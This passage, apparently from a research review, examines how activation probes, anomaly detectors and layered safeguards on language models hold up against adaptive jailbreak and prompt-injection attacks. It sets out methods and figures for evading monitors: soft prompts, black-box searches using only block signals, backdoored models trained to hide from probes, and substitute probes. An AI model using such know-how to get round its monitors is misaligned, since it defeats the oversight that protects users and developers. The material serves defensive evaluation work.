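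False alarms also add up if any detector can block a request. If ten detectors each flag 1% of harmless traffic, together they flag $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$ of it when their false alarms are independent, and 10% when they never overlap. To keep the total near 1%, the developer would have to limit each detector's false-alarm rate to about 0.1%, and each would then miss more attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the detectors' logits and setting one threshold for the result. They combined a probe with an external classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and compared this pair with a pair of external classifiers. All the systems refused 0.1% of ordinary chats. The probe and classifier together let through fewer recorded jailbreaks than either did alone, and fewer than the pair of external classifiers, which was more expensive to run.

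This seems to be because the probe and the classifier have different weaknesses. Their rankings of the jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of the two external classifiers, even though all three detectors were trained on similar data. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair using the test attacks, which makes every pair look somewhat better than it is. But equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the classifier, so their advantage probably doesn't depend on tuning the weights this way.

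A low correlation between two detectors' misses on recorded attacks may not last once someone attacks the combination, because the attacker looks for prompts that both miss. Some detectors also share weaknesses from the start. Soft prompts made for a logistic regression probe also fooled MLP probes, so combining the two would add little protection against such attacks.

Detectors that work in different ways can share a flaw. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) tested activation probes and separate guard models meant to check whether a case violates a written rule. Neither became less accurate when the rule was deleted or replaced with another. Both were recognizing cases that looked like violations without taking the rule into account, so combining them would not have corrected the error.

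### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested adaptive attacks on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, protected by two linear probes, a separate guard model, two simple text filters, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a method that runs altered copies of each prompt and takes a vote. The attacker searched for fluent prompts for 100 harmful requests, using the model's token probabilities and checking candidates against the safeguards. Each search ran three times.

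The two probes read different layers and detected rather different things:

| | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful and harmless prompts | 0.933 | 0.643 |
| AUROC, two collections of harmless prompts | 0.792 | 0.866 |
| Plain harmful prompts blocked | 89 of 100 | 21 of 100 |
| Adaptively attacked prompts blocked | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

The early-layer probe separated two harmless collections from each other better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it largely tracked topic and source. The middle-layer probe detected harm in plain requests but caught none of the attack prompts. The highest-scoring attack prompt reached −10.5, and the threshold was −5.2.

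This failure didn't depend much on the attacker adapting to the probe. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the middle-layer probe also blocked only 30 of 800 prompts from one round of searches, most of which targeted other safeguards or the unprotected model. The zero in the table may therefore reflect the limits of a simple probe that reads the prompt at one layer more than the limits of probes in general. Bailey and colleagues' generation-based probes, for example, caught most ordinary jailbreaks.

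The middle-layer probe blocked many more attacked prompts on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model that refuses more readily, but most of those attacks would have failed anyway. It blocked 48 of 100, and the attack had succeeded on only one of those 48 requests when the model had no safeguards.

Adding the early-layer probe to the middle-layer one did not help on Vicuna. The attack succeeded 73% of the time against the middle-layer probe alone and 75% against both together. The expected rate from testing the probes separately was 67%, the share of attempts in which the attack beat both probes when run against each alone.

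Chance can explain most of this gap. Without any safeguard, the attack succeeded on about 74% of requests, and the correlation between two runs was 0.62. By the formula above, it would succeed in both of two runs on $0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 67\%$ of requests. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore seem to reduce the success rate from 74% to 67%, because each search sometimes fails by chance. A developer who combines results from separate tests would count some of these chance failures as protection.

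Larger combinations were also weaker than separate tests of their safeguards suggested. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, separate tests predicted that the attack would succeed 47% of the time, but it succeeded 57% of the time against the combination. This was still better than the 65% success rate against the best of the six alone.

Most of the protection came from the guard model, which by itself reduced the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. It was less effective against a second attack, in which a language model rewrote the requests itself. That attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, although it tried only about a thirtieth as many candidates. Against the unprotected model, it succeeded only 22% of the time, compared with 74% for the first attack. A developer who had tested only the first attack would have greatly overestimated the guard model.

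The combination of all seven safeguards also refused 83% of harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, whereas Vicuna alone refused 8%. The middle-layer probe blocked 26% of these prompts, even though Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the probes' thresholds to block about 1% of a general collection of instructions. The 83% includes 60% that at least one safeguard refused when tested separately, and 23% that were refused only when all seven ran together, probably because some safeguards alter the prompt or the instructions that the model then responds to.

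## Can probes and anomaly detectors cover each other's blind spots?

Two probes trained on similar harmful examples often miss the same attacks, so a developer might gain more by pairing a probe with an anomaly detector than by adding a second probe. The probe catches activations that resemble known harm. The anomaly detector learns only from ordinary use and catches activations that look unusual. If either one can block a request, an attacker has to get a harmful answer without the model's activations looking harmful or unusual.

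Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and in ordinary use both vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A probe trained on harmful examples near (6, 0) flags any activation whose first number is above 3. An anomaly detector flags any activation more than 3 units from (0, 0), which includes about 1% of ordinary ones. The probe misses (0, 8) because its first number is 0, but the anomaly detector catches it. Both miss (1, 1), which is only 1.4 units from the center. The pair is therefore robust only if the attacker can't get a harmful answer from any activation that close to the center.

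In this example, adding the probe doesn't help against an attacker who has already evaded the anomaly detector, because no point within 3 units of the center has a first number above 3. Adding the anomaly detector helps a lot if the attacker has evaded only the probe.

### What an anomaly detector misses

Because real activations have thousands of numbers, a probe can catch shifts that an anomaly detector misses. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. If ordinary activations are roughly Gaussian and have $d$ numbers, this sum averages $d$ and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. A Llama-3-8B activation has 4,096 numbers, so the average is 4,096 and the standard deviation is about 90.

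Suppose harmful requests shift the activation by 10 standard deviations in a single direction. The shift adds only about 100 to the sum, which is close to the sum's normal variation. An anomaly detector that flags 1% of ordinary activations would catch about 11% of the shifted ones, while a linear probe that reads this direction would catch nearly all of them.

Plainly worded harmful requests seem to be a weak spot for anomaly detectors. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares an anomaly detector fitted to 200 clean examples with a classifier trained on labeled attacks. The anomaly detector trailed the classifier most on undisguised harmful requests and least on role-play jailbreaks with conspicuous framing. The gap varied by model and never exceeded 0.05 AUROC on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

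*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) reports better results for a detector that flags unusual angles and needs only 200 harmless prompts. It separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of at least 0.937 on six versions of two models, including versions with their refusals removed. Harmful prompts deviated in opposite directions in the two models, but the detector can catch both because it flags any unusual angle. However, a detector with an AUROC of 0.937 can still have low recall at a 1% false positive rate, and both models have fewer than a billion parameters.

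*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) argues for anomaly detection because new attacks and new kinds of harm keep appearing, and a classifier trained on old ones may miss them. It addresses the problem of high dimensions with a sparse autoencoder. Similar activations tend to share a small set of active latents, so the detector uses only 1% to 2% of the latents. In the Gaussian example, a detector that used just 60 directions, including the shifted one, would normally get a sum of about 60 with a standard deviation of 11, so an extra 100 would stand out.

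### Hiding from one detector and fooling the other

Bailey and colleagues tested whether soft prompts optimized against one detector also evaded others. Prompts that evaded probes did not evade anomaly detectors, but prompts that evaded an anomaly detector also evaded input-based probes, even though the attack had never used a probe's score. They saw the same asymmetry when they trained backdoored models to evade anomaly detectors. Input-based probes also missed the backdoor, but generation-based probes were affected much less.

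Bailey and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a geometric picture much like the two-number example. The region a probe scores as harmless is huge, and most of it is far from ordinary activations, so an attack on the probe usually produces unusual activations. An attack on an anomaly detector has to stay close to ordinary activations, which the probe has learned to score as harmless. They call this explanation speculative, but they did measure the transfer results.

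The picture leaves out that in high dimensions, an activation can get past an anomaly detector and still lie far along the direction that a probe reads. The soft prompts fooled the probes anyway, possibly because the attack kept trying to lower the anomaly score instead of stopping once it was under a threshold. Large deviations dominate that score, since reducing a deviation from 10 to 9 lowers the sum of squares by 19, while reducing one from 1 to 0 lowers it by only 1. So if harmful requests stand out in the direction that a probe reads, an attack on the anomaly detector will tend to remove that deviation early.

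Generation-based probes are harder to fool in this way because an anomaly detector that reads the end of the prompt does not directly constrain the activations during the answer. Bailey and colleagues suggest that attacks on a better anomaly detector for the answer might transfer to these probes. For now, their results favor combining an input-based anomaly detector with a generation-based probe, since attacks on one had little effect on the other.

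The lack of transfer doesn't show that hiding from both detectors is hard, because each attack targeted only one of them. Someone who controls a model's training can make it evade both kinds of detector at once, as Bailey and colleagues demonstrated with a backdoored model.

### Why JBShield failed

Combining two signals can also make a detector easier to evade than one that uses either signal alone. JBShield, for example, flags a prompt only if its toxic score and its jailbreak score are both high. Requiring both keeps false alarms low, but an attacker has to lower only one score, and JBShield computes each from a single layer.

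Mitra tested two rules for combining two probes, one that requires both to fire and one that requires either, and describes the choice as a trade-off between precision and coverage. If two detectors each catch 90% of attacks and their misses are independent, a rule that requires both to fire catches only 81%.

Derya and Sunar found that the attack's success depended heavily on which score it lowered. Lowering only the jailbreak score took a few steps but never produced a harmful answer. Lowering only the toxic score produced undetected harmful answers for 47 of 100 requests, even though the attack made no explicit attempt to stop the model from refusing. Adding such an attempt also gave 47 successes. The reported success rate rose from 50% to 53% only because it excluded requests for which the search found no prompt, and the second attack had more of these.

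Refitting JBShield on more or fewer examples left the attack's success rate between 44% and 64%. JBShield has a second component that steers the model's activations when it detects either concept, but 31% of the prompts from the main attack still produced harmful answers with this component switched on.

The jailbreak score still flagged every prompt from that attack, so a rule that flags a prompt when either score is high would have caught them all. Nobody has tested such a rule against an attacker who targets it. Derya and Sunar's searches stopped once JBShield no longer flagged the prompt, which requires only one score to be low enough, so they don't show whether an attacker could lower both.

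### A replacement that compares several layers

Derya and Sunar's replacement is a kind of anomaly detector that flags prompts far in Mahalanobis distance from both ordinary harmless prompts and ordinary harmful ones. Because it lets ordinary harmful requests through, either the model's own refusals or a probe must stop them.

Comparing layers helps because the attack on JBShield affected them differently. At layer 18, which the attack targeted, the attack prompts lay between the harmless and harmful groups. By layer 32, further processing had moved them toward the harmful group. Ordinary harmless and harmful prompts each stayed on their own side.

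However, the extra layers explain little of the improvement on these prompts. With a target of 5% false positives, the three-layer version caught all 164, and a version that read only layer 18 caught 98%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from looking for unusual prompts instead of requiring two high scores, and from the attack having been built to beat JBShield. Derya and Sunar tried adaptive attacks only on the three-layer version, so they can't tell how much the extra layers help against an attacker who knows about them.

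At a 1% false positive rate, the replacement caught 81% of the prompts. When set for 5% false positives, it flagged 7 of 100 harmless test prompts. Those test prompts came from the same collection of instructions as the harmless examples used to fit the detector, so it might flag a larger share of the varied requests that a public service receives.

The two detectors also did well on different jailbreaks:

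| Type of jailbreak | JBShield | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized against JBShield | about 0% | 100% |
| Optimized only to jailbreak the model | 98% | 88% |
| Evolved from jailbreak templates | 97% | 72% |
| Rewritten by a second language model | 77% | 58% |
| Encoded text | 97% | 100% |
| Translated into a less common language | 99% | 100% |

The replacement did best on jailbreaks with a strange format and worst on natural-sounding text, as one would expect of an anomaly detector. JBShield had an advantage because its developers gave it 30 examples of each type of jailbreak, while the replacement had none. Each row covers only 50 prompts, except the one for the attack on JBShield.

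### When the attacker knows the replacement

The 7% success rate against the replacement comes from the stronger of two text attacks, which tried to suppress refusal at two layers. The other tried to suppress it at one layer and succeeded on 4% of requests. Both were designed with full knowledge of the replacement's threshold and the data used to compute its distances. With 100 requests per attack, the true rate for the stronger one could be from about 3% to 14%.

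Each search could take up to 600 steps. The stronger attack took 515 on average, compared with 40 for the attack on JBShield, so Derya and Sunar report a 13-fold increase. But the average of 40 apparently leaves out failed searches. Twelve of the 100 searches against JBShield found no prompt, and if each of those ran for the full 600 steps, the average over all requests was about 107. The stronger attack would then have taken about five times as many steps. This ratio also depends on the 600-step limit, because most searches against the replacement failed and used up most of their steps. Successful searches against the replacement took 181 steps on average, which Derya and Sunar attribute to requests that already resembled harmless ones.

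An attacker may be able to do much better than 7%. Derya and Sunar report that the attacks suppressed refusal about 95% of the time and that evading the detector was the hard part, so giving evasion more weight in the search should have helped. In a trial on 20 requests, however, the lowest of five weights worked best. The evasion term may have pushed prompts away from the harmless group, as it does in the printed formula, which would explain this result. The attacks also used an adapted version of the standard search method that had failed in Bailey and colleagues' text attacks, where a different method worked.

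Soft prompts had already beaten Mahalanobis detectors that read thousands of numbers, so Derya and Sunar do not claim that the 15 numbers their detector reads are hard to control just because there are many of them. It is an open question whether suppressing refusal also conflicts with looking harmless when the attacker uses soft prompts.

### What the pair adds

Adding an anomaly detector helps against an attacker who has adapted only to the probe. Other detectors, such as text classifiers, can complement a probe in a similar way. In a prompt-injection test in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a text attack on an activation probe lowered the probe's recall from 100% to 48% at 5% false positives, but a separate text classifier's recall fell only from 63% to 60%. Together, the two would still have caught at least 60% of the attacks.

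Combining a probe with an anomaly detector offers less protection once the attacker targets the anomaly detector. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) gives an extreme case from image recognition. A Mahalanobis detector caught every altered image when the attack ignored it and none when the attack included a small penalty for detection. The attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. The images also fooled a second detector fitted to different data, so the attacker didn't need to know the exact detector. Two other anomaly scores had caught none of the images even before the attack adapted, so detecting the original attack depended heavily on what the detector measured.

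Text attacks on language models seem to face a harder tradeoff. Zhang and colleagues, whose detector learns how activations change from layer to layer on harmless prompts, tried three attacks on it with nine weights on evasion. In one attack, raising the weight from its lowest to its highest value reduced the detector's recall from 80% to 29%, but also reduced the jailbreak rate from 62% to 21%. They estimate that no setting produced undetected jailbreaks more than 19% of the time. The results vary erratically between neighboring weights, and nearly all the recall figures for two attacks are multiples of 1/21, so each may come from only about 20 prompts.

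None of these experiments uses prompts to attack a probe and an anomaly detector at the same time. Zhang and colleagues compared several detectors but attacked each one separately, as did Bailey and colleagues with their soft prompts for harmful requests. The most informative new test would optimize a soft prompt against an input-based anomaly detector and a generation-based probe at once, because attacks on one of these transferred least to the other. A second test should do the same with text, using a search method that has already evaded each detector separately.

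Both tests should hold the pair's combined false positive rate to 1% and compare the pair with the better single detector at the same rate. Otherwise, the pair could look stronger just because it blocks more harmless requests. Researchers should also repeat each search several times and check the quality of the answers that get through. If evading both detectors makes answers much worse than evading either one alone, the pair would offer some protection even against an attacker who can evade it.

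## Does keeping the probe secret protect it?

The most successful attacks on probes relied on access that a company can withhold. Bailey and colleagues needed full copies of the model and the probe to optimize their soft prompts, and their hard-token attacks still used the probe's score. Customers of a hosted chatbot have neither the copies nor the score, so secrecy might protect a probe that fails a white-box test, as long as attackers can't steal, guess or work around what the company hides.

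### What a company can hide

| What the company hides | What an attacker can't do without it |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Compute the real activations, use soft prompts or practice on the real model in private |
| The probe's weights | Calculate a prompt's score, even with a copy of the model |
| The score | Tell whether a failed attempt came close |
| The threshold | Know how far the score has to fall |
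| Whether the probe flagged a request | Tell which attempts to build on |
| That there is a probe | Know that the activations matter |

The score is probably the most important of these secrets to keep for a hosted model. Suppose evading a probe takes five changes to a prompt, and one in ten random changes is right at each step. An attacker who sees the score can confirm each change separately and needs about 50 tries, compared with about 100,000 for an attacker who learns nothing until all five changes are in place.

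Keeping the threshold secret matters less, because an attacker who sees scores can aim as low as possible. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna, every attack prompt scored far below the middle-layer probe's threshold, so the attacker didn't need to know the exact threshold. A company can at least change the threshold without retraining anything, since Kramár and colleagues, among others, set it only after training. Lowering it stops attacks that barely got through, but also causes more false alarms.

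A company can fully hide a flag only by letting the answer through. If it blocks the answer, the attacker notices that the attempt failed, although the block may look like an ordinary refusal.

Hiding the probe's existence seems to help only a little. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) studied a similar secret, whether a model has defenses, using nine attacks and 181 image classifiers. The attacker alters an image until it fools a substitute model, then submits it to the real one. The attacks worked better when both models had defenses or neither did. Against defended models on CIFAR-10, attacks built on even the least effective defended substitute lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points more than attacks built on undefended ones. On ImageNet, the difference was 1.7 points.

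The mismatch mattered much more for undefended models, where attackers who used the wrong kind of substitute lost 49 points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on ImageNet. But a company that always runs a probe can't benefit from that larger effect. It gains only if attackers wrongly assume it doesn't have one, and both Google and Anthropic have published descriptions of their probes.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

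Cryptographers have long distrusted systems that depend on a secret design. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if the enemy obtains it. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A key is short and easy to change, while replacing a widely used design is slow and expensive. Publishing the design also lets outsiders find and report its flaws.

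A company that applied this to probes would publish the design, hide the weights and treat them as the key. Anthropic comes close. Cunningham and colleagues describe how they train their probe, which layers it reads and even the proportions in which the cascade combines its scores. A linear probe on one layer of Llama-3-8B has only 4,097 weights, and a company can replace them without changing the model.

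However, a probe's weights are much easier to guess than a cryptographic key, which is random and can't be inferred from other keys. Anyone who trains a probe on similar examples of the same model's activations is likely to get weights that point in a similar direction.

Let $w$ be the direction of the secret probe and $w'$ the direction of a probe that the attacker trained, both of length 1, with a cosine of $c$ between them. To get under the threshold, the attacker has to lower the secret probe's reading, $w \cdot h$, by some amount $m$. Moving the activation a distance $r$ against $w'$ lowers that reading by $rc$, so the attacker needs

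$$r = \frac{m}{c}$$

If the attacker's own probe has a cosine of 0.8 with the company's secret probe, the attacker has to move the activation only 1.25 times as far as someone who knows the secret direction, or twice as far if the cosine is 0.5. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in magnitude, so a random guess would require a move 64 times as far, which would probably ruin the answer. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects the probe only to the extent that it differs from the one an attacker would train.

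Read strictly, Kerckhoffs's principle implies that a company should assume the weights will leak too. It would then have little reason to rely on a probe, since Bailey and colleagues conclude in the 2026 version of their paper that such monitors are not robust to adversarial attack. But a cipher may have to protect a message from a foreign government for decades, while a probe can be useful just by making misuse slower or more expensive. Fenaux and colleagues argue that obscurity often helps, but that security should not rest on it alone.

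### Attacks prepared elsewhere

Keeping the probe secret doesn't help with an openly released model, because anyone who runs the model can leave the detector out. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. That figure reflects all of each system's safeguards, so it doesn't show how much secrecy contributes.

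Probes can therefore protect only hosted models. White-box results matter for these models because they show the worst case, because someone might steal the weights, and because an attacker can develop a prompt on an open model and then try it on a hosted one.

A prompt that works against the attacker's practice model and probe must still jailbreak the hosted model and evade its probe. Suppose 10% of these prompts jailbreak the hosted model and 20% evade its probe. If the two are independent, 2% do both, so the attacker needs about 50 attempts on average and sets off the probe about 40 times. A search carried out entirely on the hosted model would probably require far more of both.

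The evidence for transfer between probes is good, but it comes from conditions that favor the attacker. Bailey and colleagues found that soft prompts optimized against one probe often fooled others, and concluded that an attacker may not need to know which detector a company uses. But all those probes used activations from the same model and were trained on the same examples, and the tests used soft prompts instead of text. An outside attacker wouldn't have the company's training data and usually wouldn't have its model.

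When the same researchers hid a backdoor from a single probe, a new probe trained on different data still detected it, but not when they hid the backdoor from 48 probes. An attacker who doesn't know the secret probe can train many substitutes and look for a prompt that evades them all, although nobody has shown that this works with text on a hosted model.

### Finding a probe's weaknesses from outside

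An attacker can also study a probe through its decisions alone. Blandfort and Graham (2025) tested this in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, on a probe McKenzie and colleagues designed to detect high-stakes conversations, where a lot could go wrong or right. Their own copy of the probe, trained on Llama-3.3-70B, reached an average AUROC of 0.91 on new datasets.

In each of 20 rounds, an attacking language model wrote a batch of conversations. It had information about what the probe was meant to detect, but no access to the probe's weights. The researchers ran the probe on each conversation, and a version of GPT-5 judged whether the conversation was really high-stakes. The attacking model then received feedback on which attempts had succeeded, with brief reasons, and used it in the next round.

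The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in the first batch, before any feedback, and in the second half of the rounds. A miss is a high-stakes conversation the probe did not flag, and a false alarm is a low-stakes one it flagged.

| Attacking model | Misses, first batch | Misses, second half | False alarms, first batch | False alarms, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 64% | 20% | 88% |
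| Llama-3.3-70B | 12% | 42% | 4% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 23% | 0% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 4% | 0% | 7% |

With feedback, GPT-5 learned to evade the probe without seeing its weights. It found, for example, that the probe often missed important administrative tasks described in a bland, procedural tone, and that legal boilerplate could make a trivial purchase look high-stakes. The first-batch figures are all multiples of 4%, so each probably comes from only 25 conversations, but chance can't plausibly explain a rise from 8% to 64%.

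Evading this probe was easier than evading a misuse detector, though. The attacking model wrote both sides of the conversation, so it didn't have to jailbreak anything. It could also choose any high-stakes subject the probe handled badly, whereas someone who wants particular dangerous information can't change the subject.

A second experiment, on the smaller model Qwen3-8B, suggests that the probe is easier to evade when the attacker can choose the subject. GPT-5's attempts to get high-stakes conversations past the probe succeeded 85% of the time when it had that choice, but only 40% of the time when the user in the conversation had to be attempting something illegal or ethically questionable. The 40% figure comes from a single run.

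Results varied widely between runs. In one run, Gemma-3-27B achieved a miss rate of 78%, but in two others it found no misses. Blandfort and Graham also disagreed with some of the judge's labels. For instance, the judge rated trouble updating the mailing address on an investment account as high-stakes. The experiment counts a miss whenever the probe treats such a conversation as routine, so some apparent misses may be reasonable decisions.

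A run of the method takes only 100 conversations with batches of five. But about half of GPT-5's attempts to evade the Llama-3.3-70B probe failed, and the probe would have flagged many of those. On a hosted service, an account with that many flags in its first 100 conversations would stand out.

### Learning only from blocks

Blandfort and Graham's attacking model also received the judge's reasons, so it had more information than a customer who sees only blocks. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in 2026, reports that an automated attack defeated the classifiers guarding Anthropic's and OpenAI's models using only whether each request was blocked. Hiding the score is therefore not enough to stop a skilled attacker. The attack targeted separate text classifiers, so it doesn't show how a probe would fare, but a probe that blocks requests also reveals whether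 each request was blocked.

The attack took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system, costing about $330, and 800,000 against OpenAI's, costing about $210. Those prices would deter almost nobody. Expertise is a bigger obstacle for now. UK AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. AISI has withheld some details to keep the attack from spreading, so in this case secrecy about the attack also protects the defenders.

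Hundreds of thousands of queries are also hard to hide. The institute ran the attack from accounts the companies had exempted from bans. It notes that OpenAI would probably ban an ordinary account after repeated flags, and it recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone.

### Making the search visible

If attackers have to search on the hosted service, the company can try to detect the search, most simply by counting flags per account. Suppose a detector flags 0.05% of ordinary requests and the company suspends any account with five flags in 1,000 requests. An ordinary customer would average 0.5 flags per 1,000 requests, and if false alarms are independent, only about 17 in 100,000 customers would reach five. An attacker with 1% of requests flagged would average ten and reach the limit 97% of the time. In practice, false alarms cluster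 on people who work with sensitive subjects, so the company would need to review accounts before suspending them.

An attacker can respond by opening more accounts. If finding a working prompt takes $F$ flags in total and the company suspends an account after $k$, the attacker needs about

$$\frac{F}{k}$$

accounts. Suppose the service blocked half of 660,000 queries. With a limit of five flags, the attacker would need 66,000 accounts, and at $1 each these would cost 200 times as much as the queries themselves. But the attacker who practiced on an open model and set off the probe only 40 times would need just eight. Account limits therefore work best when secrecy forces attackers to do most of their searching on the real service.

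Rate limits slow the search. At ten requests a minute, 660,000 queries take one account about 46 days, but 100 accounts can send them in half a day. So the company also has to make it hard to open many accounts, for example by checking customers' identities.

Companies can also delay enforcement, as Anthropic does with the flags from Claude's self-assessments. If a company suspends an account a day later, after 2,000 requests, the attacker learns only that some of those requests raised suspicion. But by then the attacker has already received any harmful answers. A company can combine the two approaches by blocking the most dangerous requests immediately and acting on the rest later.

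A more ambitious defense is a stateful detector, which looks for related requests by judging each request $x_t$ together with earlier ones, $C_s(x_1, \dots, x_t)$, rather than on its own, $C(x_t)$. Researchers first proposed stateful defenses for image classifiers, where an attacker typically sends many nearly identical images.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) explains why detecting repeated attacks by looking for similar requests is harder with language. Attackers can reword their requests freely, so the defense has to compare meanings. Many innocent users also send similar requests, so similarity alone is weak evidence of an attack. And because an attacker can use many accounts, the defense has to track everyone's traffic. As the title indicates, defenses that group similar requests do not stop these attacks.

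### Replacing a leaked probe

A company that learns of a leak can train a new probe. This takes little computing power compared with training a language model, so the company could also replace probes on a schedule. If attackers need ten days to find a prompt that evades the probe and the company changes the probe every 14 days, each prompt works for at most four days, unless it also evades the next probe.

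A company can easily keep spare probes, but making them different enough is harder. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs from 100 random starting points. For a typical design, the probe that did best in validation had a weighted test error only 0.003 lower than the median probe, so a company could switch between starting points with little increase in error. But all these probes learned from the same data and may share weaknesses. A spare with a different design might be less similar, but it can be less accurate. With the median starting point, a plain linear probe had an error of 0.064, compared with 0.025 for the best design.

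Given how soft prompts transferred between probes, a company whose input-based probe has been beaten would probably gain more by switching to one that reads the answer's tokens than by changing only the type of classifier.

A new probe could also learn from different examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how few positive examples a probe needs when harmless examples are plentiful. They trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers with as few as one to ten.

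Adding many negative examples helped. With one to ten positive examples, training on 1,750 ordinary emails instead of a balanced set let the five best probes catch an average of 9 percentage points more spam at 1% false positives. Using 340 honest answers raised recall on dishonest ones by 3 points. The benefit did not fully carry over to text messages, where recall on spam fell by 3 points.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam examples. Doubling the number of examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying the number by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the language model's style.

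These results could help a company that has seen only a few examples of a new attack and wants to catch it quickly. They are less relevant to a leaked probe, because the company still has all its original training data but lacks assurance that a new probe will stop prompts that beat the old one. Spam is also easy to detect, and the experiments by Tyagi and Heimersheim did not include harmful requests or attackers who try to evade the probe.

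### Success per query and per flag

To find out how much secrecy helps, researchers would need to measure how attack success grows with the number of queries and flags. The closest existing figures are the vulnerabilities per attempt that Cunningham and colleagues report from their red-teaming. They also report that four universal jailbreaks of their oldest system took an average of 27 hours each to find, while the only one found for the system with a single classifier took 100 hours.

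An average rate can't show whether attackers speed up as they learn how the detector behaves, or how often they trigger it. An attack that takes 10,000 queries and triggers 20 flags is a much greater threat to a service with account limits than one that takes 1,000 queries and triggers 900 flags.

A direct test would give equally skilled attackers the same hosted model and probe, but different information. One group would have the probe's weights, a second would see only its scores, and a third would see only whether each request was blocked. A fourth would see the same as the third, but could first practice on an open model with its own probes. For each group, researchers would plot the share of harmful requests that get a usable answer against the number of queries and flags so far. They could then replace the probe and count how many more times each group is flagged before it succeeds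 again.

If practice on an open model lets the fourth group succeed after a few dozen flags, hiding the probe's weights and scores adds little protection, and account limits won't stop a determined attacker. If that group still needs tens of thousands of flags, secrecy gives the company time to notice the search and suspend the accounts, even though the same probe would fail a white-box test.

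## What counts as evidence that a detector is robust?

The three views of activation-based detectors rest largely on different kinds of test. The first relies mostly on soft-prompt attacks by researchers with white-box access, the second on red-teaming of whole systems through ordinary accounts, and the third on fixed collections of jailbreaks. The same probe could fail the first kind of test and pass the other two, so the results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers spent years learning which tests to trust, and most of what they learned applies to probes.

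### Lessons from image classifiers

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from one conference. Seven had looked robust because they disrupted the calculations that attackers use to improve an image step by step. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's later defense also did this. New attacks that worked around the disruption broke six of the seven defenses completely and the other partly.

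Carlini, Athalye, Papernot and colleagues (2019) turned such experience into a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They advise researchers to state exactly what the attacker knows and can change, and to check the attack as well as the defense. For example, a tailored attack that does worse than a generic one is probably faulty. Shah and colleagues' trained attacker failed this check on one model, where fixed jailbreaks succeeded more often.

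Most developers soon knew they should run adaptive attacks, but many ran weak ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defenses whose developers had already tried to test them adaptively.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues argued in October 2025 that research on language models had overlooked these lessons. Many developers tested their defenses only on old jailbreaks or with generic automated attacks. To show how misleading such tests were, the researchers attacked 12 published defenses, choosing for each the methods they thought most likely to work. They used gradient calculations, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model repeatedly revises its prompts, and a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

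The defenses included added instructions, training on known attacks, separate filter models, and methods that hide a secret from the attacker. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated graders can be fooled too.

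The table shows their prompt-injection results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack comes with the benchmark, and the search could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defense | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
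| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON looked perfect against the fixed attack, but the search succeeded against both most of the time. PIGuard resisted best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without a defense.

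The same experiments show why a test needs a baseline without the defense. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense. Anyone testing a filter on that model with that attack would have measured a 0% success rate and might have credited the filter.

None of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested was an activation probe. The closest was circuit breakers, a training method that acts on the model's activations. Bailey and colleagues had already bypassed it with soft prompts, and Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate against it with text prompts.

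### A new attack for every change to the defense

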